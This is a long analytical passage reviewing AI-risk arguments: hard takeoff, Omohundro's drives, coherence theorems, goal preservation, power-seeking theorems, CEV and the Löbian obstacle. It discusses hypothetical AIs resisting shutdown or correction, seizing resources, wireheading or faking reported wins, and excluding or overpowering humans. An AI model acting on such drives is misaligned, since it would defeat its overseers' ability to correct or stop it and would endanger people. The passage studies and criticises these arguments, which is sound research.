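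In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sketched how an AI without hands could get such a factory. In his scenario, the AI works out how to predict protein shapes and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It then uses the proteins to build molecular machinery, which builds better machinery.

Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of this scenario in 2008, arguing that a week-old machine whose only visible act was to order a few proteins would have to know enough to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. The first step, predicting protein shapes, has since proved easier than the scenario suggests. AlphaFold, a trained network from Google DeepMind, became very good at it by 2020 without being a general intelligence. But most of Hanson's objection concerns the harder steps that come afterward.

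### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky used the phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much further improvement each improvement produces. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows.

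Fermi's team slowly pulled out a control rod until k reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, and they shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The level rose this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

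Yudkowsky wrote that he was not arguing by analogy, but the example of a nuclear chain reaction shows the difference between the size of a return and the time it takes to arrive. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory gets its returns late, like the delayed neutrons, while one that can rewrite its software or rent more computers gets them promptly.

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the returns. Let A be the AI's ability, and suppose that it grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself:

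dA/dt = cA<sup>p</sup>

The exponent p measures how much present ability helps with the next gain. Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of p. The solutions for three values are:

- for p = 0.5, A = (1 + 0.05t)<sup>2</sup>
- for p = 1, A = e<sup>0.1t</sup>
- for p = 2, A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

| p | First doubling takes | Second | Third | Tenth |
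|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 187 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | under 4 days |

Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long as the last. Below p = 1, doublings take longer and longer, but growth never stops. To level off completely, as the compiler did, the AI would have to run out of possible improvements. At p = 1, growth is exponential. Above p = 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time, ten years for p = 2. No real machine could do this, so the result only means that growth continues until something outside the model stops it.

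A value of p above 1 doesn't guarantee a hard takeoff, though. If p is 1.1, ability in the model takes a century to become infinite. After 20 years it has grown 9.3-fold, compared with 7.4-fold under exponential growth, and anyone measuring a real system would have trouble telling the two apart.

Yudkowsky described three possible futures that roughly match these cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last. Engineers might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made, and a million copies would achieve only a little more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the thinking done in the economy, whose doubling time falls to between a month and a year. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence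 explosion", one AI quickly gets large returns and leaves everyone else behind.

His main evidence for the explosion came from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a thousand times. So evolving better minds apparently did not become drastically harder as our ancestors became more intelligent. People have also never been able to use their inventions to make their own brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself.

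Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky also pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking as room for improvement, and Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Hanson's answer seems right. The evolutionary record is some evidence of how hard it was for natural selection to reach the human level, but much weaker evidence of how hard it is for an engineer, human or artificial, to go beyond it.

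Yudkowsky didn't claim to know the curve, and in 2008 he said he would stick to qualitative predictions. But he thought a process feeding back into itself should either flatline or explode. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". Likewise, in the model, only p = 1 gives exponential growth. But the world economy has many loops in which one thing speeds up another, and Hanson observed that "usually it all adds up to exponential growth". A model with a single loop leaves out whatever slows the loop down, and a real takeoff would need a loop much stronger than all of those effects together.

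### A few deep insights or many small ones

Hanson thought the next century might well bring a jump to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times as fast as before, probably through software copies of human brains rather than designed AI. The dispute was mostly about whether one project could grow that fast by itself.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools, including tools for improving computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had a self-improving toolkit and a long head start in one of the century's most powerful technologies, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and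 users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak. A computer helped with only part of the work of making better computers, and a mouse could not design a better mouse. Yudkowsky wrote that if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, there might have been "a situation on our hands".

When the disagreement turned to what minds are made of, Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces that developers can add or exchange separately. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he had gone on to build CYC. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. If content matters most, developers who share standards can accumulate it together, and a project starting from scratch will struggle to catch up, let alone take over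 the world.

Hanson also tried to estimate how many insights the single-winner story required. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. That would be far too little, because he put the growth from an unimportant program to one that could take over the world at more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was requiring too much growth in the first stage. He expected programmers to spend years pushing the AI to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and the rest of the growth would follow from that.

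Yudkowsky regarded CYC as hopeless. Its "knowledge" consisted mostly of English words attached to symbols, and he suggested replacing the words with random strings to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before if its labels were replaced in the same way. He saw intelligence as the ability to learn, which he thought came mostly from architecture, and architecture mostly from deep insights. He expected a well-designed mind to need so little data that it could learn enough from a small group of programmer-teachers and, later, from material online.

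Deep learning has partly contradicted both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could create human-level intelligence, but developers have since made much progress by training large networks on raw text. Yudkowsky was right that hand-entered facts would not be enough, but the text that replaced them is an enormous stock of human content, and Hanson had insisted that any successful AI would have to inherit something like it. The insights behind the networks also needed far more data and computing power than Yudkowsky's small group of teachers suggests.

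Yudkowsky also had a reply that didn't depend on a single winner. Even if many AIs advanced together and sold one another their improvements, he argued, nobody could install those improvements in a human brain, so people would be "like a country that no one can invest in". People would soon be too slow to be worth employing, and AIs that didn't care about them could easily agree to exclude them.

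Hanson answered that the AIs would rely on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that attacking humans would endanger those institutions. His argument depends on whether the AIs could take away people's rights without making their own less secure. History is not reassuring, since many societies have protected property among citizens while taking it from outsiders. So Hanson could be right about how progress spreads, and people might still lose control to a population of machines rather than a single superintelligence.

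### What readable code was for

Hanson summarised the case for a takeoff in order to criticise it. In his summary, a machine can rewrite all of its source code, whereas people understand so little about their own brains that they mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. Hanson objected that the machine would still have to know which edits would help, and Yudkowsky agreed that a weak AI would get no further than a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Yudkowsky expected the really fast part of the takeoff to begin when the AI could do AI theory, and he tied it to "the AI's full understanding of its own source code".

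Compact, readable code made such understanding seem achievable. Yudkowsky usually contrasted it with the brain, which he described in 2013 as "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code" that doctors can barely read, let alone edit. In 2008 he had expected even people running on computers to fall behind AI for this reason, and had asked who would trust "a giant messy undocumented neural network". That phrase fairly describes a large language model. In this respect, today's systems are more like brains than like the seed AI he expected to win.

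Yudkowsky thought an AI could be dangerous even if its code wasn't readable at the start. In what he called the "major nightmare scenario", programmers with little insight build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself by doing low-quality work very quickly until it is as intelligent as a very clever person, and only then does it understand intelligence well enough for an intelligence explosion.

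He also allowed that researchers might smoothly improve a mind that could not handle self-modification, perhaps as far as average human ability. He thought this less likely and said it would count somewhat against him. But he predicted that such a mind would not keep improving smoothly past the cleverest people while still lacking insight into its own workings. This prediction was unusually definite for the debate, and it concerns roughly the path that developers of trained systems have taken.

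A trained system has another way to improve. Its weights are unreadable, but the program that trains it is fairly short and readable, and an AI that is good at research could improve that program and use it to train a successor. Yudkowsky's broad 2013 description of self-improvement covered this case, since it included an AI that writes a new version of itself or an entirely new AI.

However, a trained system would improve itself more slowly than a program that edits its own code, because every large training run takes time and a great many chips, which somebody else has usually made. A data centre is also harder to hide than such a program. An AI could still make quick gains between training runs by writing better software around the model or by making the model cheaper to run. But the argument that self-improvement leads to a single winner is weaker for a trained system, because it relied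 on gains that were fast, private and independent of suppliers.

Readable code also helped keep the machine's goals fixed. In Yudkowsky's default case, a carelessly built AI changes itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Eventually it can guarantee that a change will leave its values intact, and from then on they "freeze (forever)". A network that trains a successor has no such guarantee unless it finds a way to read the new weights.

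## Why every design was expected to become a utility maximizer

Omohundro thought a machine's original design would matter little in the long run. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, which he took from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He expected a self-improving machine to eventually state its goals clearly and protect them, even if its makers had built something much messier.

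Omohundro gave a shorter version of the argument in a ten-minute talk at the University of Memphis in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. "I don't care what the goal is," he said. He also didn't care whether the system's makers had used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because he expected the same pressures to act on all of them. If he was right, the difference between designed and trained systems is only temporary, because a network without a goal slot would eventually build one.

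Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. Unless its makers were very careful, he said, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, even though nobody had given it any of these aims. He was more guarded in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* than in the talk. He called these tendencies "drives" there because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he was arguing for careful design and did not think disaster was certain.

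### From a buried goal to a written one

The argument starts with a system that has a goal and can change its own software or hardware. A faster algorithm would help it in everything it does from then on, so it has a strong reason to make such changes. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would harm its pursuit of the original goal for just as long. The system therefore has a reason to study itself closely before it changes anything.

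A self-improving system also has a reason to work out what its goal is. Its makers may have left the goal "buried, encoded in an algorithm", but its later versions will change themselves too, and they can serve its present goal only if they know what it is. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books but never makes this goal explicit to itself. A stray mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, could turn it into an agent that burns books.

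Most systems will have several goals that conflict. If the chess robot should also play checkers, it needs a way to decide how much chess to give up for a game of checkers. A utility function settles this by giving every outcome a number.

Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. A system that could not touch its own code might build other agents to do the work, or run a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that. This assumes the system already cares a great deal about the improvement, since one that would gain only slightly might not bother.

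The argument also assumes that the system considers actions outside its assigned task. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its makers defined. More computing power would let the program examine more chess positions, but would never lead it to the idea of guarding its power supply. This objection is right about Deep Blue, which represented nothing but chess. It is less reassuring for a network trained on a large part of what people have written, including much about computers and off switches.

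### Going round in circles

Omohundro still had to explain why the system's preferences would fit a utility function at all. In his example, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He said such an agent would travel in circles, wasting time and energy without improving its situation by its own standards.

To make the loss easier to count, suppose the agent starts in Memphis with $3,000 and will always pay $100 to move to a city it prefers.

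| Move | Money left |
|---|---|
| Memphis to Chicago | $2,900 |
| Chicago to New York | $2,800 |
| New York to Memphis | $2,700 |

The agent is back in Memphis with $300 less, and it still prefers Chicago. After ten rounds it has no money left, although each move looked like an improvement.

No set of numbers for the three cities can describe these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher one than Chicago, and Chicago a higher one than Memphis. If the agent instead prefers Memphis to Chicago, the numbers 3 for Memphis, 2 for New York and 1 for Chicago describe its preferences. It then pays at most $200, to get from Chicago to Memphis by way of New York, and stays there.

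This is the simplest coherence argument, meaning an argument that an agent can be made to lose resources for nothing if it does not act as an expected utility maximizer. Omohundro said that markets and natural selection also push agents to lose such weaknesses, but only the ones that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could look for all its weaknesses in advance, and would have a reason to remove them if the repair did not take too many resources. In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economics.

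### Does an AI have to avoid exploitation?

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, took this argument apart. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, first looked at the mathematics. An agent is sure to act as an expected utility maximizer if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two prospects, it prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
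- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give it B.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and keep B when the risk is large enough.

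The Memphis loop supports only transitivity. Philosophers have constructed similar arguments for independence and completeness, though the use of the completeness arguments for AI is disputed. Nobody has constructed one for continuity that ends in a certain loss. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.1% or one in a billion. This looks odd, but the agent does avoid a risk in return for its penny. Bales thought this gap could probably be repaired, for example by treating continuity as a simplifying assumption.

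He had more serious doubts about whether a capable AI would avoid exploitation at all. Company boards face harsh competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Since boards continue to vote this way, either the weakness does them little harm or the method has benefits that make up for it.

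A circular preference is mainly a danger if somebody knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it. Anyone who wants to cheat an AI can also use fraud, threats or better information, which work on consistent agents too. Being consistent also takes effort. Nobody can compute expected utilities over a really detailed description of the world, and effort spent approximating them can't be spent on other things, such as learning how financial markets work.

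The agent may even judge that the repair makes things worse. Suppose the Memphis traveller builds a successor that is the same except that it prefers Memphis to Chicago. The successor might pay $100 to go from Chicago to Memphis. The original prefers Chicago, so it would see this as paying for a worse outcome. It might still accept the change to avoid paying fares endlessly, but the change is no longer an obvious improvement. This is awkward for Omohundro, whose agent is supposed to judge every change by its current preferences.

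Bales reached the weaker conclusion that advanced AI would be pushed towards behaving more like an expected utility maximizer, especially in situations it often meets and where others are likely to exploit it. That seems about as much as the argument can support. He also doubted that AI systems would rewrite themselves to become consistent, so he relied instead on pressure from developers improving their systems and keeping the most capable ones. This makes his version easier to apply to trained systems than Omohundro's.

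### A utility function for everything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic problem in 2018. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to every alternative, so the agent's actual behaviour gets the highest possible score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. It counts as an expected utility maximizer, but it has no plans that would require resources.

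The Memphis traveller's choices can be shown to be coherent in the same way. If it values the journey, or likes to visit the three cities in that order, then $300 is the price of a round trip. It wastes money only if it cares about nothing except which city it is in. So we can't predict from coherence alone that an AI will try to change the world. We would also have to assume that the AI cares how the world turns out.

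Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts defends the connection by starting with an agent that already cares about something. Whatever its goals are, the agent does best by valuing things consistently and maximizing the expected total value. An agent with weak or confused goals therefore has a reason to become more consistent, which is the "force" in the AI Impacts title.

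This is a good answer for an agent with half-formed goals, but it gives the twitching creature no reason to change, because the creature doesn't care about anything. It also doesn't determine what the agent cares about, since someone whose main concern is keeping promises can be as consistent as someone who wants to own everything.

Another possible answer comes from training. Developers reward AI agents for finishing long tasks, and a system that keeps undoing its own work will finish fewer of them. Training should therefore remove many circular preferences without any self-modification. This is probably the better argument for present systems, but it depends on what developers reward, whereas Omohundro's argument was supposed to hold for every design. Researchers have since tried to measure how coherent language models' choices are.

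### When an agent keeps its goal

Omohundro expected that once a system had an explicit utility function, it would protect that function from change. In his words, "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". Bostrom had made the same argument about top goals in 2003. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a restatement on Omohundro's website, adds that the chess robot would resist attempts to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

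In the talk, Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that an agent will protect its utility function. One is a utility function that refers to itself. If it rewards the agent for the time during which its stored utility function is zero, the agent does best by overwriting that function. Another arises when the function takes up a lot of storage, since the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. He thought neither of these two cases very likely.

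He found the last exception more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. An agent might give itself a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so would badly hurt the agent too, and then show others its new utility function to deter them. This case may not be unusual, because it could arise wherever AI systems bargain with others who can inspect their goals.

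Eight years later, Everitt, Filan and colleagues at the Australian National University turned the main argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They modelled an agent whose every action both does something in the world and chooses the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent adds up the utility it expects in the future, multiplying each later step by another factor of γ, a number below 1, so that the near future counts for more.

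In their example, an AI plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose γ is 0.9. A constant reward of 1 is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that the AI expects an average reward of 0.6 if it keeps trying to win, and 0.1 if it stops caring. Everitt and colleagues distinguished three types of agent, which would see the choice like this:

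| Agent | How it judges the change | Value if it keeps its goal | Value if it changes its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the new utility function | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By the old one, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 | Is indifferent, so may change it by accident |
| Realistic | By the old one, knowing it will stop trying to win | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

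Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only change itself in ways that leave its choices equally good by its original utility function. It can still make itself faster, for instance. The earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar result, but with the added condition that the agent changes itself only if it strictly gains by doing so.

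An agent therefore preserves its goal only if it foresees what a change would do to its later behaviour and judges the result by its current goal, which intelligence alone does not guarantee. Omohundro discussed a different failure, wireheading, in which the agent keeps its utility function but tampers with whatever the function measures. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize a stored count of its wins, he said, it can increase the count directly. He thought designers could avoid this by writing the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

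A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* excludes the reinforcement learning agents of the time from the paper's argument because they might hijack their own reward and, lacking a model of themselves, might never become superintelligent. The footnote limits the argument to a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs. This restriction is reasonable, but it means the argument no longer supports the claim that the original design doesn't matter.

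The realistic agent is safe only if its initial utility function is right. Everitt and colleagues warned that the agent would resist if its designers made a mistake and wanted to correct it. They also warned that an agent meant to learn its values gradually would want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. These warnings go beyond the theorem, which covers only changes the agent makes to itself. The theorem also doesn't rule out the AI tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

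Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent knows exactly what each change to itself will do, and they named removing this assumption as an important next step. A network that trains a successor does not have this information.

### From useful power to seized power

The last and best-known part of the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will want the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, a chess robot would try to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to get more space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal would make it care whom it hurt.

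David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that this claim runs several things together. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from Bostrom's 2012 statement of it and separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
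- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for an AI catastrophe depends on the last claim, but its defenders have often argued mainly for the first. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Omohundro's robot has none of these values, since its only goal is to play chess.

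The same assumption appears in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a MIRI paper in which Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to state Omohundro's argument mathematically. In their model, an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will strip it of resources if these help its goals elsewhere. Any people living there lose everything, even though the agent has nothing against them. So the defenders have a good answer when an agent is indifferent to people, or cares about them too little to give up what it could gain by taking their resources. Thorstad argues that they have to show that developers will build such agents.

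Some researchers have tried to show that most goals lead to power-seeking. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, compares how many options different actions leave open. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to stay. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is in the room. If the room has 99 places, the agent prefers the room to shutdown in 99% of rankings. Turner and colleagues concluded that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They conjectured that agents optimizing them would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

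Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 999 states and the room still has 99, the best state is in Dreamland in about 91% of the assignments. A defender who accepts this result must also accept that adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. The defender could object that an agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and the next, but would then be admitting that counting states doesn't reveal what an agent will want.

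This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because training doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad points out that he could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that thinking of more crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him more likely to commit one. The theorem is still somewhat useful as a warning that a goal has to be fairly specific before an agent will accept being switched off. Defenders can also argue that training will go wrong in some systematic way, but Thorstad finds the known examples far too mild to support a forecast of catastrophe.

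Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, has less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. Suppose it values the results of cooperation at 40, victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Fighting is then worth it only if its chance of winning is above 40%. This is somewhat reassuring while AI systems are weak, but the same calculation would favour an attack later if they became much stronger and their goals stayed the same.

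### The step that needs self-modification

An AI that plans ahead to bring about some lasting result has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, even if it can't rewrite its own software and has no explicit utility function. These dangers could therefore arise in a trained system whose goals nobody can find in its weights.

Omohundro argued that a system with buried and partly inconsistent goals would turn itself into one with a single explicit utility function, so its original design didn't matter. The argument depends on this self-modification, which requires a system that already has goals, tries to improve its own workings, and can predict what its changes will do. He included goals in his definition of an intelligent system, so his argument cannot show that a trained network will have any. Training can make a network's behaviour more consistent, but it doesn't give the network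 an explicit goal or make it protect one.

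## What the picture told researchers and policymakers to do

If a machine will keep its first goal forever and nobody can stop it, choosing that goal is its makers' most important decision. But in 2004 Yudkowsky ranked this choice second in difficulty among three problems. He thought the easiest was keeping a goal fixed while the machine rewrote itself, which he called "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". The hardest was finding any way to specify a goal that wouldn't lead the machine to wipe out humanity by default. He found arguments about what the goal should be so distracting that he set a price for having them on his mailing list, starting at $10 for 48 hours. Even so, he proposed an answer, coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

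### What CEV asks the machine to compute

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Fred can also be wrong about himself. He decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. A machine that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and that he hopes to outgrow his own. Without the hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concluded that the murder was not part of Fred's volition.

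CEV applies this treatment to everyone alive. In outline, the machine has to:

1. model each person's mind in as much detail as the task requires;
2. estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together;
3. find the wishes on which these improved people strongly agree;
4. act on those wishes and leave other matters open.

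The estimates can go wrong in several ways. A person's future wishes may depend on chance, which Yudkowsky called spread. They may contradict one another, which he called muddle. They may also be so distant from the person's present views that explaining them would take years of education. All of these should make the machine more cautious. If it can't get a clear enough answer, it should call a programmer or shut itself down.

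Agreement depended on how strong and settled people's wishes were as well as how many people shared them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. The machine would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the machine might stop people from destroying cheesecake, but it shouldn't fill their lives with it.

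Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. The machine would first work out what sort of machine people would want, and might then replace itself with something quite different. Two days after drafting the essay, he decided even his rules for weighing agreement were probably too restrictive for a first version, because they could make later improvements hard to adopt.

### Why he preferred it to a list of values

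A list of human values leaves some out. Yudkowsky imagined those values as a sum of hundreds of terms, U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + … + U<sub>245</sub>. If programmers copy only the first ten, even perfectly, the machine gives no weight to the other 235. If safety is on the list and liberty isn't, the machine will give up any amount of liberty for the slightest gain in safety. This objection to listing values is strongest against a machine that pursues an explicit goal without limit.

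A fixed list of values also makes its writers' mistakes permanent. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They didn't want values to change at random either, so they needed a procedure that could distinguish moral progress from other changes in values.

The last reason was political. Programmers had no right to more say than anyone else, and a goal that favoured them would give everyone else a reason to fight over the machine. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. They would not accept "become an atheist", just as he would not accept "follow the Qur'an". But both sides might accept advice to consult an improved version of all humanity, so he tried to follow that advice himself.

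### Objections to CEV

Some of Yudkowsky's readers feared a tyranny of the majority and asked why the machine shouldn't follow each person's volition separately. He replied that a collective procedure could later decide to protect individuals, whereas a purely individual one could never change the rules for how people affect one another. With an individual procedure, the programmers would have to get those rules right at the first attempt, including who counts as a person and what to do about infants, whose extrapolated wishes might not include growing into human adults.

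The majority might also be selfish even after extrapolation. If only 20% of people cared about fairness, the other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" and refused to write a bill of rights to prevent it. He expected at least three of any ten rights he wrote down to be wrong. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, without being able to edit it.

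That is rather weak protection. Yudkowsky himself expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, as the year 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. So the judge could not rely on horror to tell a disaster from moral progress.

Another worry was that a very detailed prediction of a person might be a person, and that the machine would create and then delete them. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher predictions would be enough. Without fully simulating anyone, the machine might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. He admitted that a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results, and he had no solution.

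Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, objected that even a perfectly working CEV would be unethical, because people want to set the conditions of their own lives. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this, since he wanted the machine to set a few background rules and then give people's direct votes more weight as they grew wiser. But people would not have voted on the arrangement itself, so the objection still has some force against whoever switches the machine on.

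Cortese proposed that the AI should instead raise human intelligence to its own level each time before improving itself further. This was meant to avoid the need for a goal that survives self-modification, but it still requires one, because the AI would have to keep the goal of raising human intelligence every time it rewrote itself.

### Can a machine prove that its successor is safe?

Because the imagined machine rewrote its own code, researchers treated keeping its goals stable as a mathematical problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an AI might make a million changes to its code, one after another, and that every one had to avoid catastrophe. They hoped for strong guarantees because a computer chip is far more predictable than the outside world. They also had a theoretical model, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that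 the change is worthwhile.

A difficulty arises when such a machine builds something more capable than itself. Suppose it runs a boiler and opens a valve only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the boiler won't burst. It designs a faster machine with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't check all the new machine's proofs in advance, since it wants the new machine to find proofs that it can't find itself. It therefore needs a general argument:

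1. The new machine will open a valve only if it has proved that this is safe.
2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
3. So whenever the new machine opens a valve, it is safe.

The first line follows from the new machine's design, but the old machine can't prove the second. If it could, it could also prove that its axioms never lead to a falsehood such as 0 = 1 and are therefore consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

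The old machine can't avoid this by limiting the second line to statements about valves. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. The old machine would therefore have to find every safety proof on its own, which would leave little reason to build a successor.

The machine could give its successor weaker axioms, because a strong system can prove that a suitably weaker one is reliable. But a machine that starts with ten levels of strength and loses one with each successor can make only ten successors, and the institute had been thinking of a million changes.

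Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, nine years after Yudkowsky had called goal stability relatively straightforward. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein included it in the research agenda they wrote for MIRI in 2014, now known as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They called the wider problem of trusting a successor whose specific actions are too clever to predict "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge. The agenda also covered decision theory, reasoning about mathematical facts that an agent hasn't had time to work out, and designing agents that let people correct them.

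MIRI studied idealized agents that act only on formal proofs, though it didn't expect real AI systems to work this way. It thought that someone who can't explain how even these agents should trust a successor doesn't yet understand the problem. This is reasonable as basic research, but the results are hard to apply to a trained network because there is no agreed way even to state "the next network will have the same goals" as a mathematical claim. The obstacle doesn't show that safe successors are impossible, since people trust doctors and engineers without proving anything about them.

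### Why a careful team seemed better than public rules

A hard takeoff would leave no time for a second attempt, so it mattered a great deal who made the first one. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky marked regulation and "relinquishment" (agreeing not to develop the technology) with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus sign.

He thought more computing power would help people build an AI but would not help them make it friendly, so every year of delay would help careless projects more than careful ones. With enough computing power, any good programmer might be able to build an AI, and eventually somebody might create one by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first became feasible.

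He also expected even an all-out project to need at least ten times as much programming for the rest of the AI as for friendliness, so he thought a careful team need not fall behind. This would change if computers became so powerful that developers could evolve an AI by brute force, because friendliness would then be most of the work. In that case, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

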